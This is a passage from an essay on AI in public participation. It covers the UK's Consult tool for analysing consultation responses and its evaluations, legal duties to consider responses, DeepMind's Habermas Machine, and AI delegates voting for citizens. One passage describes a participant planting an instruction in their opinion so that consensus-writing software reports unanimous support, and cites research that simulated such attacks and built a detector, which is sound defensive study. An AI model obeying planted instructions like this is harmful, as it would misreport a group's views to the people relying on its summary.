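In the 2021 selection, recruitment by local organisations was much harder to check than the first lottery, for which the organisers put the code online and streamed the draw live. The organisers told the local organisations to recruit people at least two steps removed from their own contacts, ideally by knocking on doors, but Curato and colleagues found that this often did not happen. Lockdowns prevented door-knocking in many places, approaching strangers was dangerous in some cities, and inviting people at random to a political event was risky in authoritarian countries. Some hosts recruited friends, former colleagues or relatives of acquaintances. One from Latin America said that people had to come from your own life, "like your sister or whatever".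 The final panel still matched the world's population closely on the chosen measures, so its statistics could not show how some members had entered the pool.

Citizens had no say over the question, either. A committee of experts decided that members should discuss how humanity could respond fairly and effectively to the climate and ecological crisis. The software filled quotas that reserved about a third of the places for people who did not think climate change was a global crisis, but the experts had already settled that point in their wording of the question. Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the discussions they analysed. They also found no deep criticism of capitalism, and suggested the experts' choice of evidence as one possible reason.

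## What is gained and lost when software reads public comments?

Members of the Global Assembly at least discussed the question with each other. People who answer a written consultation never meet, so the views they seem to share depend on who reads their responses. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year. Some attract more than 100,000 responses, which can take officials or contractors months to work through. LLMs can do most of this reading in hours.

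### How responses become themes and counts

Traditionally, analysts read a sample of responses and list the themes they find. They then read the rest, tick the themes each response mentions and count the ticks. Consult, a tool built by the government's Incubator for AI, works in much the same way. DSIT's *Consult*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in May 2025, sets out what the software does. With the officials' part added, the steps for each question are:

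1. The LLM labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
2. It reads the responses in batches and proposes themes for each batch.
3. It merges similar themes into one list and rewords them neutrally.
4. Officials approve the list, and can add, edit or remove themes.
5. The LLM goes through every response again and assigns themes from the list.

A dashboard shows how often each theme came up, and officials write the report. In a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the themes might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

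A point can get lost at several of these steps. Merging can hide a precise objection in a broad theme. Neutral wording puts "this will ruin my shop" and "this will save my shop" under the same heading, and only the label from the first step distinguishes them. A reason missing from the approved list will not be counted, however many people gave it.

### How closely Consult matches human readers

The Scottish Government was the first to use the Consult software on a live consultation, which concerned the regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures and drew some 2,000 responses. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues report in *Consult Evaluation* (2025) that six officials checked the themes the software had assigned to every response and left them unchanged for 60%. The evaluators also calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of the software's themes that were right with the share of the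 right themes that it found. A perfect match scores 1, and if a reviewer ticks themes A, B and C but the software ticks only A and B, the score is 0.8.

The Independent Water Commission then used Consult on more than 50,000 responses to its review of the water industry. The largest test was the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation on changes to disability and health benefits. According to Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked 87,738 answers.

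| Consultation | Consult compared with reviewers (F1) | Reviewers compared with each other (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 0.76 | Not tested |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability and health benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The UK government concluded that its Consult software is at least as accurate as people. That may be true, but the comparisons favour the software. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that, in the water review, Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. Agreeing with at least one of two groups is much easier than two groups agreeing with each other, and a program that copied one group's answers would have scored 100%.

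A less obvious problem with the benefits test was that reviewers saw the software's themes before giving their own. They left 73% of its answers unchanged, while two reviewers who checked the same answers matched each other on 65%. If each reviewer independently changed 27% of the answers, both would leave only 53% unchanged (0.73 × 0.73). The reviewers would therefore usually match each other less often than either matched the software, even if the software were no better than they were.

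The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports two tests of the department's own tool for sorting consultation responses. The tool scored 0.75 when compared with people who had sorted the responses without seeing its work, and 0.93 when compared with people who had corrected its work. Anchoring, the tendency to stick with the first answer one sees, may explain only part of the gap, because the two tests used different consultations. The lower score is still close to those that human analysts get when compared with each other, so the software seems to sort responses about as well as people do.

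Consult is also far cheaper. For the water review it took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The government projects that the tool could save 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million, if departments used it widely, which they do not yet do. Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* said in September 2026 that the team could not take on new consultations, was testing Consult on a few live ones and planned a wider roll-out in 2027. The Department for Transport had already rolled out its tool by April 2026, according to Horton (2026), in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*.

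### Forty responses out of 2,000

Suppose a council proposes to close a road to through traffic and receives 2,000 responses. Most are about noise, parking and trade. Forty also say that the only other route for fire engines passes under a bridge too low for them. If they are right, the council cannot go ahead with the plan as it stands. The software sorts the other 1,960 responses perfectly, but it files these forty under "noise", which they also mention, and its summary omits the problem with the bridge.

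The summary left out what the council most needed to know, although the software filed 98% of the responses correctly. The average F1 score is even higher, at 0.99, because the forty responses get partial credit for "noise".

A consultation collects reasons, and a reason can be decisive even if only one person gives it. Accuracy averaged over responses is therefore not a good test of the software, as it would be if a consultation were a vote, where losing 2% of the ballots at random would rarely change the result. Numbers are also a poor guide to public opinion, because people choose whether to respond. The Department for Transport makes both points in its evaluation, and warns that a more common theme is not necessarily more important to a decision. Numbers still matter when they show how many people a proposal would hurt, or how strongly they feel.

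The evaluations of Consult would probably not have caught the missing bridge. The benefits test checked whether the software ranked themes in the same order as reviewers did, but it left out any theme that came up in fewer than 5% of responses, and the bridge came up in 2%. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of answers, and the evaluators reasonably took this as reassurance that the list had missed no common theme. But 4.5% of the answers in that phase is about 3,200, which could easily include a small group with a decisive objection.

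The Scottish results are more worrying. Reviewers marked nearly 800 answers as containing a reason that was not on the list, but the software marked only 47. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added this mark, they also removed the software's label "No Reason Given". So the software sometimes recorded people as giving no reason when they had given one that was not on the list.

Reviewers later found that most of these reasons had been on the longer list the software produced before shortening, so its reading was only partly at fault. They also wished they had changed its themes less. Consult looks for common themes because its designers built it to. A capable LLM could instead pick out any claim in the responses that would defeat the proposal if true, and the council could then check it, for example by measuring the bridge.

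The Department for Transport's tool searches for "golden insights", rare points that matter for policy. In live use, 90% of the rare points on the officials' final lists were already on the tool's initial lists. But officials had reviewed those initial lists alongside only a random sample of responses, so they would probably have missed most of the rare points that the tool missed. The blind test covered only the main themes. A better test would be to plant a few responses that point out a known flaw in the proposal and see whether it reaches the decision-maker.

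### Do AI summaries leave out minority views?

A fair summary of public comments should include minority views, even if they may not defeat a proposal. To test whether LLM summaries do this, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected written opinions from 3,000 Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five LLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then produced 750 summaries from groups of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view and rated a summary on how well it represented that view, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was as a basis for policy.

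The researchers used these ratings to train a small model to predict what people would think of a summary, then used it to score summaries from 18 LLMs. They found that the summaries systematically under-represented minority views and that the order in which an LLM received the opinions also affected its summary.

The evidence is useful but indirect. The model's scores correlated only at about 0.48 with people's ratings, though they did better than those of the LLMs the researchers tried as judges. All the summaries came from LLMs, so the study does not show whether an official would have been fairer to minorities. Newer LLMs may also do better than those of 2025.

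Minority views differ from the views of minority groups. The benefits evaluation found that reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.4% of answers from disabled people and the same share of answers from people without a disability. This is good evidence that the list of themes did not neglect disabled people as a group, but it does not show whether the list missed an unusual argument that only a few of them made.

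Human analysts leave things out too. In an early test of Consult, two policy advisers chose the same themes only 62% of the time and made procedural errors, such as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place, in 29 of 1,200 cases. Human analysts are also slower. The University of Bath reports that they took an average of 63 hours to analyse text that its own tool, DECOTA, analysed in ten minutes.

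Tired readers make scattered mistakes, so one analyst may miss some of the forty warnings about the bridge that another catches. If the software's list of themes leaves out the bridge, all forty are missed. But people also work from lists, which they usually write after reading only a sample. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends a sample of 100 to 200 responses. Someone who reads 100 of the 2,000 has about a one in eight chance of seeing none of the forty warnings. If only four people had noticed the bridge, the chance of missing it would be about four in five. In large consultations, human analysts sometimes never read the remaining responses, whereas the software processes them all.

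### Reading the summary and meeting the legal duty

In England, the courts require public bodies to take the results of a consultation "conscientiously" into account. Public bodies must also consult while they can still change their minds, explain their proposals well enough for people to respond intelligently, and give them enough time to do so. These four requirements come from a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent, and the Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014.

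The High Court found in 2025 that Lambeth council in London had acted unlawfully in setting up a low-traffic neighbourhood, according to Local Government Lawyer. The council's failure in its duty to consider responses conscientiously was decisive, as it had overlooked a detailed presentation from a residents' group. Leaving out forty warnings about a low bridge would be just as hard to defend.

English law has long allowed ministers to rely on summaries by officials. But in a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal held that ministers do not automatically count as knowing what their officials know. A decision may therefore be unlawful if the briefing leaves out something the minister was legally bound to consider. On this reasoning, whether an official who reads only an AI summary has met the duty probably depends on whether the summary contains everything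 important, which the official cannot tell from the summary itself.

No English court seems to have ruled on whether reading by software counts as consideration. In its transparency record, DSIT acknowledges "legal and process-based concerns" about ensuring that all responses are "appropriately read and considered", and leaves lawyers and departments to work through them. The Department for Transport says the human decision-maker remains accountable. During the water review, officials also read stakeholders' responses by hand. This was probably wise, but it meant that people read the responses from organisations while software read most of those from the public.

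American law puts more weight on the agency's published answer. Before a federal agency adopts most rules, it must invite comments, consider them and explain its decision, and courts require it to respond to the significant ones. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not adequately answered commenters' concern about whether the plan still made sense if some states dropped out. The decision did not depend on the number of comments.

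In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court held that the official who makes a decision must consider the evidence, but that "competent subordinates" may sift and analyse it first. Whether an LLM counts as a competent subordinate is an open question. Since the Court's fourth *Morgan* ruling, in 1941, courts have usually refused to examine officials' private thought processes. So an agency could lose in court if its software missed a significant comment, but might win if the software found the comment and wrote a convincing reply, even if no official had thought about it.

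Federal agencies have sorted comments by software for years, mainly to group identical letters from mass campaigns. This is fairly harmless, because one copy of a letter is enough to learn its reasons. Using software to draft rules is newer. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump set up to cut spending and regulation, had built an AI tool to identify federal regulations for repeal, and that the housing department had already used it on more than 1,000 sections of its rules.

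In January 2026 ProPublica revealed that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google Gemini, citing agency records and interviews with six staff members. An agency lawyer had invited colleagues to a demonstration of AI's "potential to revolutionize the way we draft rulemakings". According to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, thought drafting a rule should take no more than 20 minutes, and the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Officials apparently expect AI to do "80% to 90%" of the work of writing a regulation (Ascher, 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*).

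A quick first draft of a rule need not harm participation, since the public still comments on it. The risk is greater later, when the agency decides whether a comment is a reason to change the rule. If software has written the rule, sorted the objections and drafted the replies, an official who is short of time may check only that the replies read well.

### Bedsted's objection and the cost of doing without

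Bjørn Bedsted, who co-wrote a study of digital participation for the European Parliament, thinks better software would not solve the problem. In *Can digital tools revive European democracy?*, a 2026 ESMH interview, he argues that AI synthesis takes agency away from citizens, who are supposed to deliberate, negotiate and decide together what their discussion concluded. If AI can do this for citizens, he adds, it could also do it for elected politicians, and we would not need them either.

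This is a strong objection to letting software write the conclusions of a citizens' assembly, but a weaker one to Consult. People who respond to a consultation never had the chance to agree on a conclusion, and an official or a contractor always wrote the summary. Bedsted would probably reply that this is what is wrong with consultations, since he also criticises digital tools that merely collect large amounts of input for somebody else to analyse. In that case, he objects mostly to consultations themselves, and having civil servants read every response would not satisfy him.

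The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, stresses the risks of not using AI. Its *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* warns that governments without these tools may reach fewer people, design participation processes badly, or drop them for lack of money. It also warns that AI may silence minority views and that officials may trust it too much. The companion chapter, *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, reports an estimate by the council in Cambridge, England, that an AI tool halved the time it needed to analyse residents' comments on a design code. The French government received 1.9 million online submissions to its national debate in 2019, more than any one person could have read.

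Both sides have a point, and the OECD's is stronger where the realistic alternative is reading only a sample of responses or not consulting at all. But the benefit depends on what governments do with the time they save. Scottish officials said Consult gave them more time to think about what the responses meant. The evaluations don't show that any government changed its mind more often as a result, and the OECD accepts that AI cannot strengthen the weak link between participation and decisions.

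In its consultation on disability benefits, the government chose not to ask about its most disputed proposal, a stricter eligibility test for the personal independence payment (PIP). A campaign website asked people anyway what losing PIP would do to their lives, and the department used Consult to sort those answers too. On 1 July 2025, the day after the consultation closed, the government withdrew the stricter test because its own MPs were rebelling. That decision did not depend on the software's count of themes, however accurate the count was.

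Software could give respondents back a little of the agency Bedsted wants for them. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a tool that transcribes small-group discussions and identifies themes while people are still in the room, so that they can challenge its interpretation. In a written consultation, a council could similarly email each respondent the themes assigned to their response. Someone who had written about the low bridge and received only the theme "noise" would see that the bridge had been left out.

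## Can AI write a group's agreement or stand in for its members?

Google DeepMind has built the kind of system Bedsted objects to, one that writes a group's conclusions for it. Its designers have used it only in experiments. Other researchers have built software that joins a discussion or chooses between policies on behalf of a particular person.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The Habermas Machine plays the part of a mediator who talks to each side in private and then proposes wording that everyone might accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five. A group spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

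1. Each member privately writes a short opinion and gives reasons.
2. The machine drafts several statements of the group's common ground.
3. The members rank the drafts, and everyone receives the winner.
4. Each member privately writes a critique of it.
5. The machine drafts revised statements, the members rank those, and they then choose between the old winner and the new one.

Two LLMs do the drafting. One, trained on statements that earlier groups rated highly, writes 16 candidate statements from the members' opinions. The other predicts how each member would rank the 16, based on what that member wrote. The system then counts these predicted rankings as votes and selects the winning statement. It repeats the process to give members several drafts to choose from.

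An LLM often writes the same thing twice in different words, so the rule for counting the predicted votes has to handle near-copies. Suppose three members like a compromise, two like its opposite, and the LLM words the compromise in three ways. If only first choices counted, the three supporters could split their votes, giving each version one, and the opposite would win with two. The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs, so every version of the compromise beats the opposite by three votes to two.

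As with the ten voters and their playgrounds, choosing this rule means choosing between values. For a 2022 predecessor of the machine, DeepMind researchers compared a rule that maximised the group's total approval with one that considered only the least satisfied member. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay by members of the design team, suggests that changing the rule could give minorities more weight.

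### What the experiments found

The team compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as mediator and was offered a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. Members saw one statement from the machine and one from the mediator, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also endorsed it more strongly, even after the team adjusted for the machine's statements being longer. The margin is modest, and the mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions.

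Members preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the original about two thirds of the time. In a further test, they ranked revised drafts lower when the machine had written them without seeing the critiques. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and the team estimated that the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%, which rose to 36% after the critiques. So the statements reflected more than the majority's opinion, and members who objected could change the text.

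Groups also became less divided. The team measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 percentage points. The gap grew by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority widens the gap by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching sides in every fifth group. In one set of groups, the share that ended up unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

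The article's summary contrasts this with groups whose members "directly exchanged views" and showed no change. But those 372 people only read and rated each other's written opinions. Nobody in either condition had a conversation, so the study cannot show what five people would have done in a 15-minute face-to-face discussion. An exploratory analysis also found similar movement in the rounds that the human mediator won, so private mediation may matter more than whether a person or a machine does it.

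The largest claim comes from a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. They met online for three one-hour sessions in 2023 and discussed nine questions, without the expert evidence that a normal assembly hears. On five of the nine, different groups tended to move the same way. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit did not move. The groups may have moved together because they found the better argument, or because the machine steered them. To test for steering, the team checked whether groups moved further when the machine's statements leaned the same way. They tended to, but the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. This is reassuring, though a sample of 200 could easily miss a small effect.

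The machine doesn't check facts either. If all five members wrongly believe that a fire engine fits under the low bridge, it will write a clear and popular statement based on that belief. It also relies on members to be sincere, which is easier to expect from paid volunteers than from people with money or a neighbourhood at stake. Someone could even add an instruction to their opinion telling the software to report unanimous support. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulated such attacks on LLMs that write consensus statements, and studied how their success varied with the balance of opinion in the group and the attacker's rhetoric. The thesis also develops a defence that includes software for detecting the planted instructions.

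### The charge of deliberative technosolutionism

In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Journal of Deliberative Democracy, 2025), Oleart and Palomo Hernández apply Morozov's idea to the people who run and study minipublics. They call the belief that technology can fix the problems of citizens' assemblies "deliberative technosolutionism". They argue that supporters describe these problems as technical ones, such as size, speed and translation, and stop asking whether minipublics are a good way to do politics at all.

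Some of their evidence comes from the European Citizens' Panels, in which the European Commission brings together people from across the EU to make recommendations. At a 2023 panel on virtual worlds, which they observed, an artist appeared as an avatar and described the metaverse as a free space where people can escape the injustices of the physical world. For the second session, the organisers sent participants goggles so they could meet inside a virtual version of the Commission. The goggles made it harder for older and less technical people to take part, and the session went ahead almost entirely by ordinary video call. The final recommendations called for close cooperation with the private sector. At another panel that year, on studying and training abroad, organisers used the image generator DALL-E to create portraits of people the policy should help. Several portraits showed women of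 colour, who were mostly missing from the panel.

These observations show that the organisers chose a technology before they had a use for it, as Morozov would expect. They are weaker evidence that the technology shaped the recommendations, since there was no comparable panel without goggles. The panels also show how much power human staff already have over a group's conclusions. They summarised the discussions, merged the proposals and wrote the final list that participants voted on. The Habermas Machine does similar work, but its users at least rank several drafts and see their critiques change the text.

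Critics mainly target the Habermas Machine itself, which Oleart and Palomo Hernández call a sort of "deliberation without citizens". Participants write to the software and rank what it returns, but never answer one another. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, counts only four points at which they take part, two to write and two to evaluate. Nobody has to defend a view to someone it would harm, or has the chance to be persuaded by that person. An article in Communications of the ACM adds that the most meaningful democratic work happens in the friction between people, which the machine avoids. This objection is sound, since members of a group give their reasons only to the machine.

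Another criticism is that the Habermas Machine makes agreement the goal. Its designers say they chose the name because Habermas proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Palomo Hernández replies that this misreads Habermas, for whom people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement but need not reach it. In a 2022 article, Habermas called consensus "unattainable". *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the same objection from another critic, Volpe, and concludes from it that endorsement alone is a poor measure of deliberation, and that people must also be able to trace what happened to their contributions and contest it.

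The machine's objective function is built from predicted approval, which matters more than whether its designers misread Habermas. In the terms of Habermas's 1968 lecture, this turns the practical question of which norms people have good reason to accept into the technical question of which wording they will accept. The two questions can have different answers. A vague statement that the town should "balance safety and convenience" might win more approval than a statement that the group is split over closing a road.

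The designers answer that a statement can record agreement on one point and disagreement on another, and that members may endorse it because it describes the dispute fairly. This would answer much of the criticism if it happened often, and a city could explicitly ask for such statements. Palomo Hernández also overstates his case when he describes the machine as adding up approval in a utilitarian way. That description fits the 2022 predecessor, but the later version counts predicted rankings.

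The last criticism is that participants join as individuals, and no union, party or residents' association has a role at any stage. Oleart and Palomo Hernández would rather strengthen such organisations than improve the panels. An organisation can keep pressing a council that has ignored a recommendation, which five strangers who have never met cannot do. But the objection also applies to citizens' assemblies that use no software, as both authors accept, so someone who supports those assemblies cannot use it only against the software.

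### The argument from scale

The best-known argument on the other side comes from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who thinks AI could help more people take part by supporting either very large online discussions or many small panels with rotating members. Citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members. If a country of 10 million adults held 100 assemblies a year with 100 members each, it would offer 10,000 seats a year, and the average adult would wait 1,000 years for one. Landemore accepts that her proposal gives up the ideal of everybody taking part in one discussion, and that we would have to "settle for an approximation".

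The Habermas Machine's designers make a similar case. They cite the political scientist James Fishkin, who argued that it is hard to combine equality, mass participation and real deliberation in one democratic process. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, they imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everyone. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which they could not do if one model read all 1,000 opinions at once.

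Splitting people into small groups can also lose a widely known fact. Suppose 1,000 residents sit at 100 tables of ten, and one person at each table knows that the bridge is too low for fire engines. If every table's statement leaves out points that only one member made, none of the statements will mention the bridge. Each of the 100 would see that their own table had dropped the warning, but not that 99 other people had raised it. If the same 100 people had filled ten of the tables, the warning would have reached the next level in ten statements.

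The essay opens with the process that produced the American kidney rules, and treats its length as the only serious limitation. That is a fair complaint, but patients and doctors used some of that time to examine modelled results and object to them. Software could shorten the reading and drafting between rounds. People who spent five minutes on an opinion, without seeing modelled results, would probably have endorsed a pleasant statement about fairness and long life.

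Fishkin and his colleagues at Stanford offer a stronger reply, because in their version people still talk to each other. They run deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of people before and after they study and discuss an issue. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes a poll held in six middle-income countries. Groups of eight to ten people met by video, and software managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not spoken, intervened when someone was uncivil and moved the group through the agenda. Near the end of each session, it helped the group write questions for experts. The event took about ten hours.

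In one study of Stanford's platform, participants rated software-moderated discussions as highly as human-moderated ones on several measures, including whether the group had considered opposing arguments. Fishkin and colleagues (2025) later argued that automated moderation lets more people deliberate and improves the quality of their deliberation. The evidence comes partly from the people who built the platform, and participants can rate a poor discussion highly. But the software leaves the arguing and the conclusions to the participants, so the objection that citizens never meet does not apply. A city could run hundreds of such groups for the cost of a few assemblies, if people were willing to join them.

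Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, turn this into a general rule. They want AI to help citizens find information, put their views into words and understand opponents, but not to take over "the responsibilities that define citizenship". Software may make information easier to reach, but should not shorten the work of weighing other people's reasons. They also warn that users may prefer validation to challenge, which is a reason not to judge a system by how much people like its output. The rule is sensible but hard to apply. They count finding areas of agreement among AI's useful tasks and cite the Habermas Machine as an example, although Bedsted wants to leave that task to citizens. A mediator's draft seems acceptable if the group treats it as a draft and has time to rewrite it, but if the group only ranks drafts, the software has largely determined what the agreement says.

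Oleart and Palomo Hernández are not persuaded by arguments from scale. They think larger panels would still have little connection to wider public debate, and that the companies that own the technology would gain influence and good publicity. Landemore herself has said that the companies' incentives conflict with the common good, although she advised OpenAI's 2023 programme to fund public participation in AI. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the ten projects the programme funded. They found that the teams shared several assumptions they rarely stated, and suggested looking for other kinds of participation outside the technology industry.

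### A software agent for every citizen

Moderators and mediators still need people to take part. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed a more radical way to save people's attention, which he called augmented democracy. In an election, a voter who likes one party's health policy and another's tax policy has to choose between the two programmes. Few people have time to vote on every policy separately, so Hidalgo suggested that each citizen could train a software agent to vote for them or advise them.

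Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested the first step, predicting what a person would choose. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers used a website to make 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the main candidates' programmes. The researchers turned each choice into a short text giving the person's age, sex, education, politics and home area, and which of the two proposals they preferred. They used the texts from half the volunteers to fine-tune several LLMs, then had the LLMs predict the choices of the other half.

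The most accurate model, LLaMA-2, was right 77% of the time, and the next three were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The LLMs also tended to be more accurate than simply assuming that people always choose their own candidate's proposals. They were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for people without one. These LLMs are several generations old, and newer ones would probably do better.

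The test is limited evidence that personal agents would work, because the LLMs learned from other people's choices and made the same prediction for anyone who fitted the same description. Two 26-year-old liberal men in Rio de Janeiro with master's degrees would get the same prediction, whatever they thought. A personal agent would need to know more about the person it represents. In 2024 a team led by Joon Sung Park at Stanford gave an LLM transcripts of long interviews with 1,052 Americans about their lives and had it answer a standard social survey as each of them. It matched their answers 85% as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later. People's own consistency is a useful benchmark because a delegate can't be expected to match a person's answers better than that person does.

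### Errors that change the result

Even fairly accurate AI delegates can distort a vote. Suppose 1,000 residents fit the same description, and 600 want a clinic while 400 want a bridge. If each delegate picks the likeliest answer, the clinic wins by 1,000 votes to 0. The delegates are right for 600 people, but the other 400 residents' preferences aren't counted. If each delegate instead chose at random, with a 60% chance of picking the clinic, the total would be about right, but a delegate would match its own resident only 52% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A simulation can therefore describe a population well while representing its members badly. Gudiño and colleagues found that adding LLM predictions to a small sample gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone.

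Delegates can also skew a vote by representing one group more accurately than another. Suppose that 100 liberals all want the clinic and 100 conservatives all want the bridge, and that delegates are right for 75% of the liberals and 65% of the conservatives. The clinic gets 75 votes from the liberals' delegates and 35 mistaken votes from the conservatives' delegates, so it wins by 110 to 90 even though the residents were tied. Lower accuracy for one group works like giving its members a smaller vote, and no one would see this in the published result.

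An experiment with live delegates suggests that flattening also happens in what they write. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agent joins discussions at intervals the user sets and writes an opinion for them. The agents also propose and rank joint statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and had hosted 140 discussions.

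The researchers measured how alike the opinions in a discussion were, on a scale where 1 means two texts have practically the same meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes scored 0.745 on average, compared with 0.649 when the agents had first interviewed their users on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote alone began with the same phrase, although almost all of the agents had substantial notes. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, probably on a wider range of LLMs, were just as alike.

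Only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people who agree to be interviewed may have more distinctive views, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap probably arises because an agent with little information about its user writes what its LLM would normally write about the subject. An interview helps, but it takes up the time that the agent was supposed to save the user. The researchers also compared ten ways of producing a joint statement. No method was best both at writing something that the agents recognised as their own view and at writing something useful to a policymaker.

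Gudiño-Rosero's thesis extends the idea from citizens to political parties. It builds agents from the records of Swiss members of parliament, groups them by party, and has them deliberate to see whether their statements cover more of a party's internal differences than its official communications do. Oleart and Palomo Hernández complained that AI deliberation leaves out organised groups, and this method would bring them back as software. A simulated party might help a voter find out what its members disagree about, but people could not join it and it could not call a demonstration.

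### Would a perfect prediction count as a vote?

Better LLMs may remove most of these errors, so the harder question is what would happen if they removed all of them. Isaac Asimov imagined something close to this in his 1955 science fiction story "Franchise", in which a computer interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country.

If votes exist to find out what people want, there is good reason to count a perfect prediction of someone's vote. São Paulo's districts have about 375,000 residents each, and very few of them vote in the participatory budget. Perfect predictions for everybody else would give a say to carers, shift workers and people who never heard about the vote. Only those who now decide for the rest would lose influence. People also already let others act for them. Shareholders, for example, appoint proxies to vote at company meetings, and those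 votes count even if the shareholders are not following the meeting.

One difficulty is deciding what the system should predict. A perfect forecast of what São Paulo's residents would do is that nearly all of them would not vote. To cast votes for them, the system has to predict what they would choose if they took part, and that depends on how they took part. Someone might pick one project on a phone in ten seconds and another after an evening with the neighbours. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people said after nearly a third of discussions that their own view had moved closer to the group's. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, conclude that a collective will does not exist apart from the procedure that expresses it. They would use AI syntheses as a compass to help people see where they might go, and warn against letting them settle decisions.

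Circumstances such as the weather or the order of names on the ballot affect real votes too, but a ballot's authority comes from the voter having cast it, not from its accuracy. Similarly, even if a bank knows for certain that a customer would accept a loan, it still needs the customer's signature. Voting also lets people do something unexpected and gives them a reason to think about the question beforehand. If predictions counted automatically, people would have less reason to form new opinions, and the system would increasingly be predicting from old ones.

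The signature example also supports part of the case for delegates, since customers can authorise someone else to sign for them and that signature counts. Likewise, an imperfect delegate may be able to cast a person's vote if the law allows it and the person has chosen the delegate, given it instructions and kept the power to overrule it. A prediction that nobody authorised is not a vote, however accurate it is. The delegate's accuracy affects whether choosing it was wise.

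On Low and colleagues' website, users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them an action that may have misrepresented them. But the researchers write that users need not be aware of most discussions their agent joins. If an agent joins ten discussions in a week and its user reviews only the action shown in the email, the other nine contributions rest on a general permission the user gave months ago. Low and colleagues also cite a formal test by Jarrett and colleagues, under which an agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same result as it would have with that person present. This test suits groups of five, but in a landslide vote among thousands, an agent that voted the wrong way every time would pass it.

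A more cautious design would have the agent recommend how to vote and let the citizen cast the vote. Citizens would still have the authority to decide, but might use little of their own judgement. Reviewers who saw the Consult software's themes before giving their own left 73% of its answers unchanged, and a voter given a completed ballot on 60 proposals would probably change a smaller share. An agent that set out the arguments on both sides before asking for a choice would leave more of the decision to the voter but save less time.

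Any AI delegate good enough to trust would hold a detailed record of its user's political views. Countries made the ballot secret so that employers, landlords and governments could not buy votes or punish people for them. Gudiño and colleagues hope that competition between LLM providers would limit manipulation, since people could switch. But switching would not delete what the first company had learned, and a landlord or official who obtained the record would know how the user was going to vote.

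## Do citizens withdraw when AI enters public decisions, or push back?

Albert Hirschman argued that people can respond to a failing organisation by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. Residents who think software has taken over a consultation can do either, or they may not mind. The argument about depoliticisation holds that participants lose control over a choice between values and that public conflict over it then fades. Exit and acceptance would both reduce public conflict, while voice would increase it. Protesters in Boston and England chose voice, but few uses of AI in participation are dramatic enough to bring people onto the streets. Most of the evidence on the others comes from surveys and experiments.

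### The AI penalty

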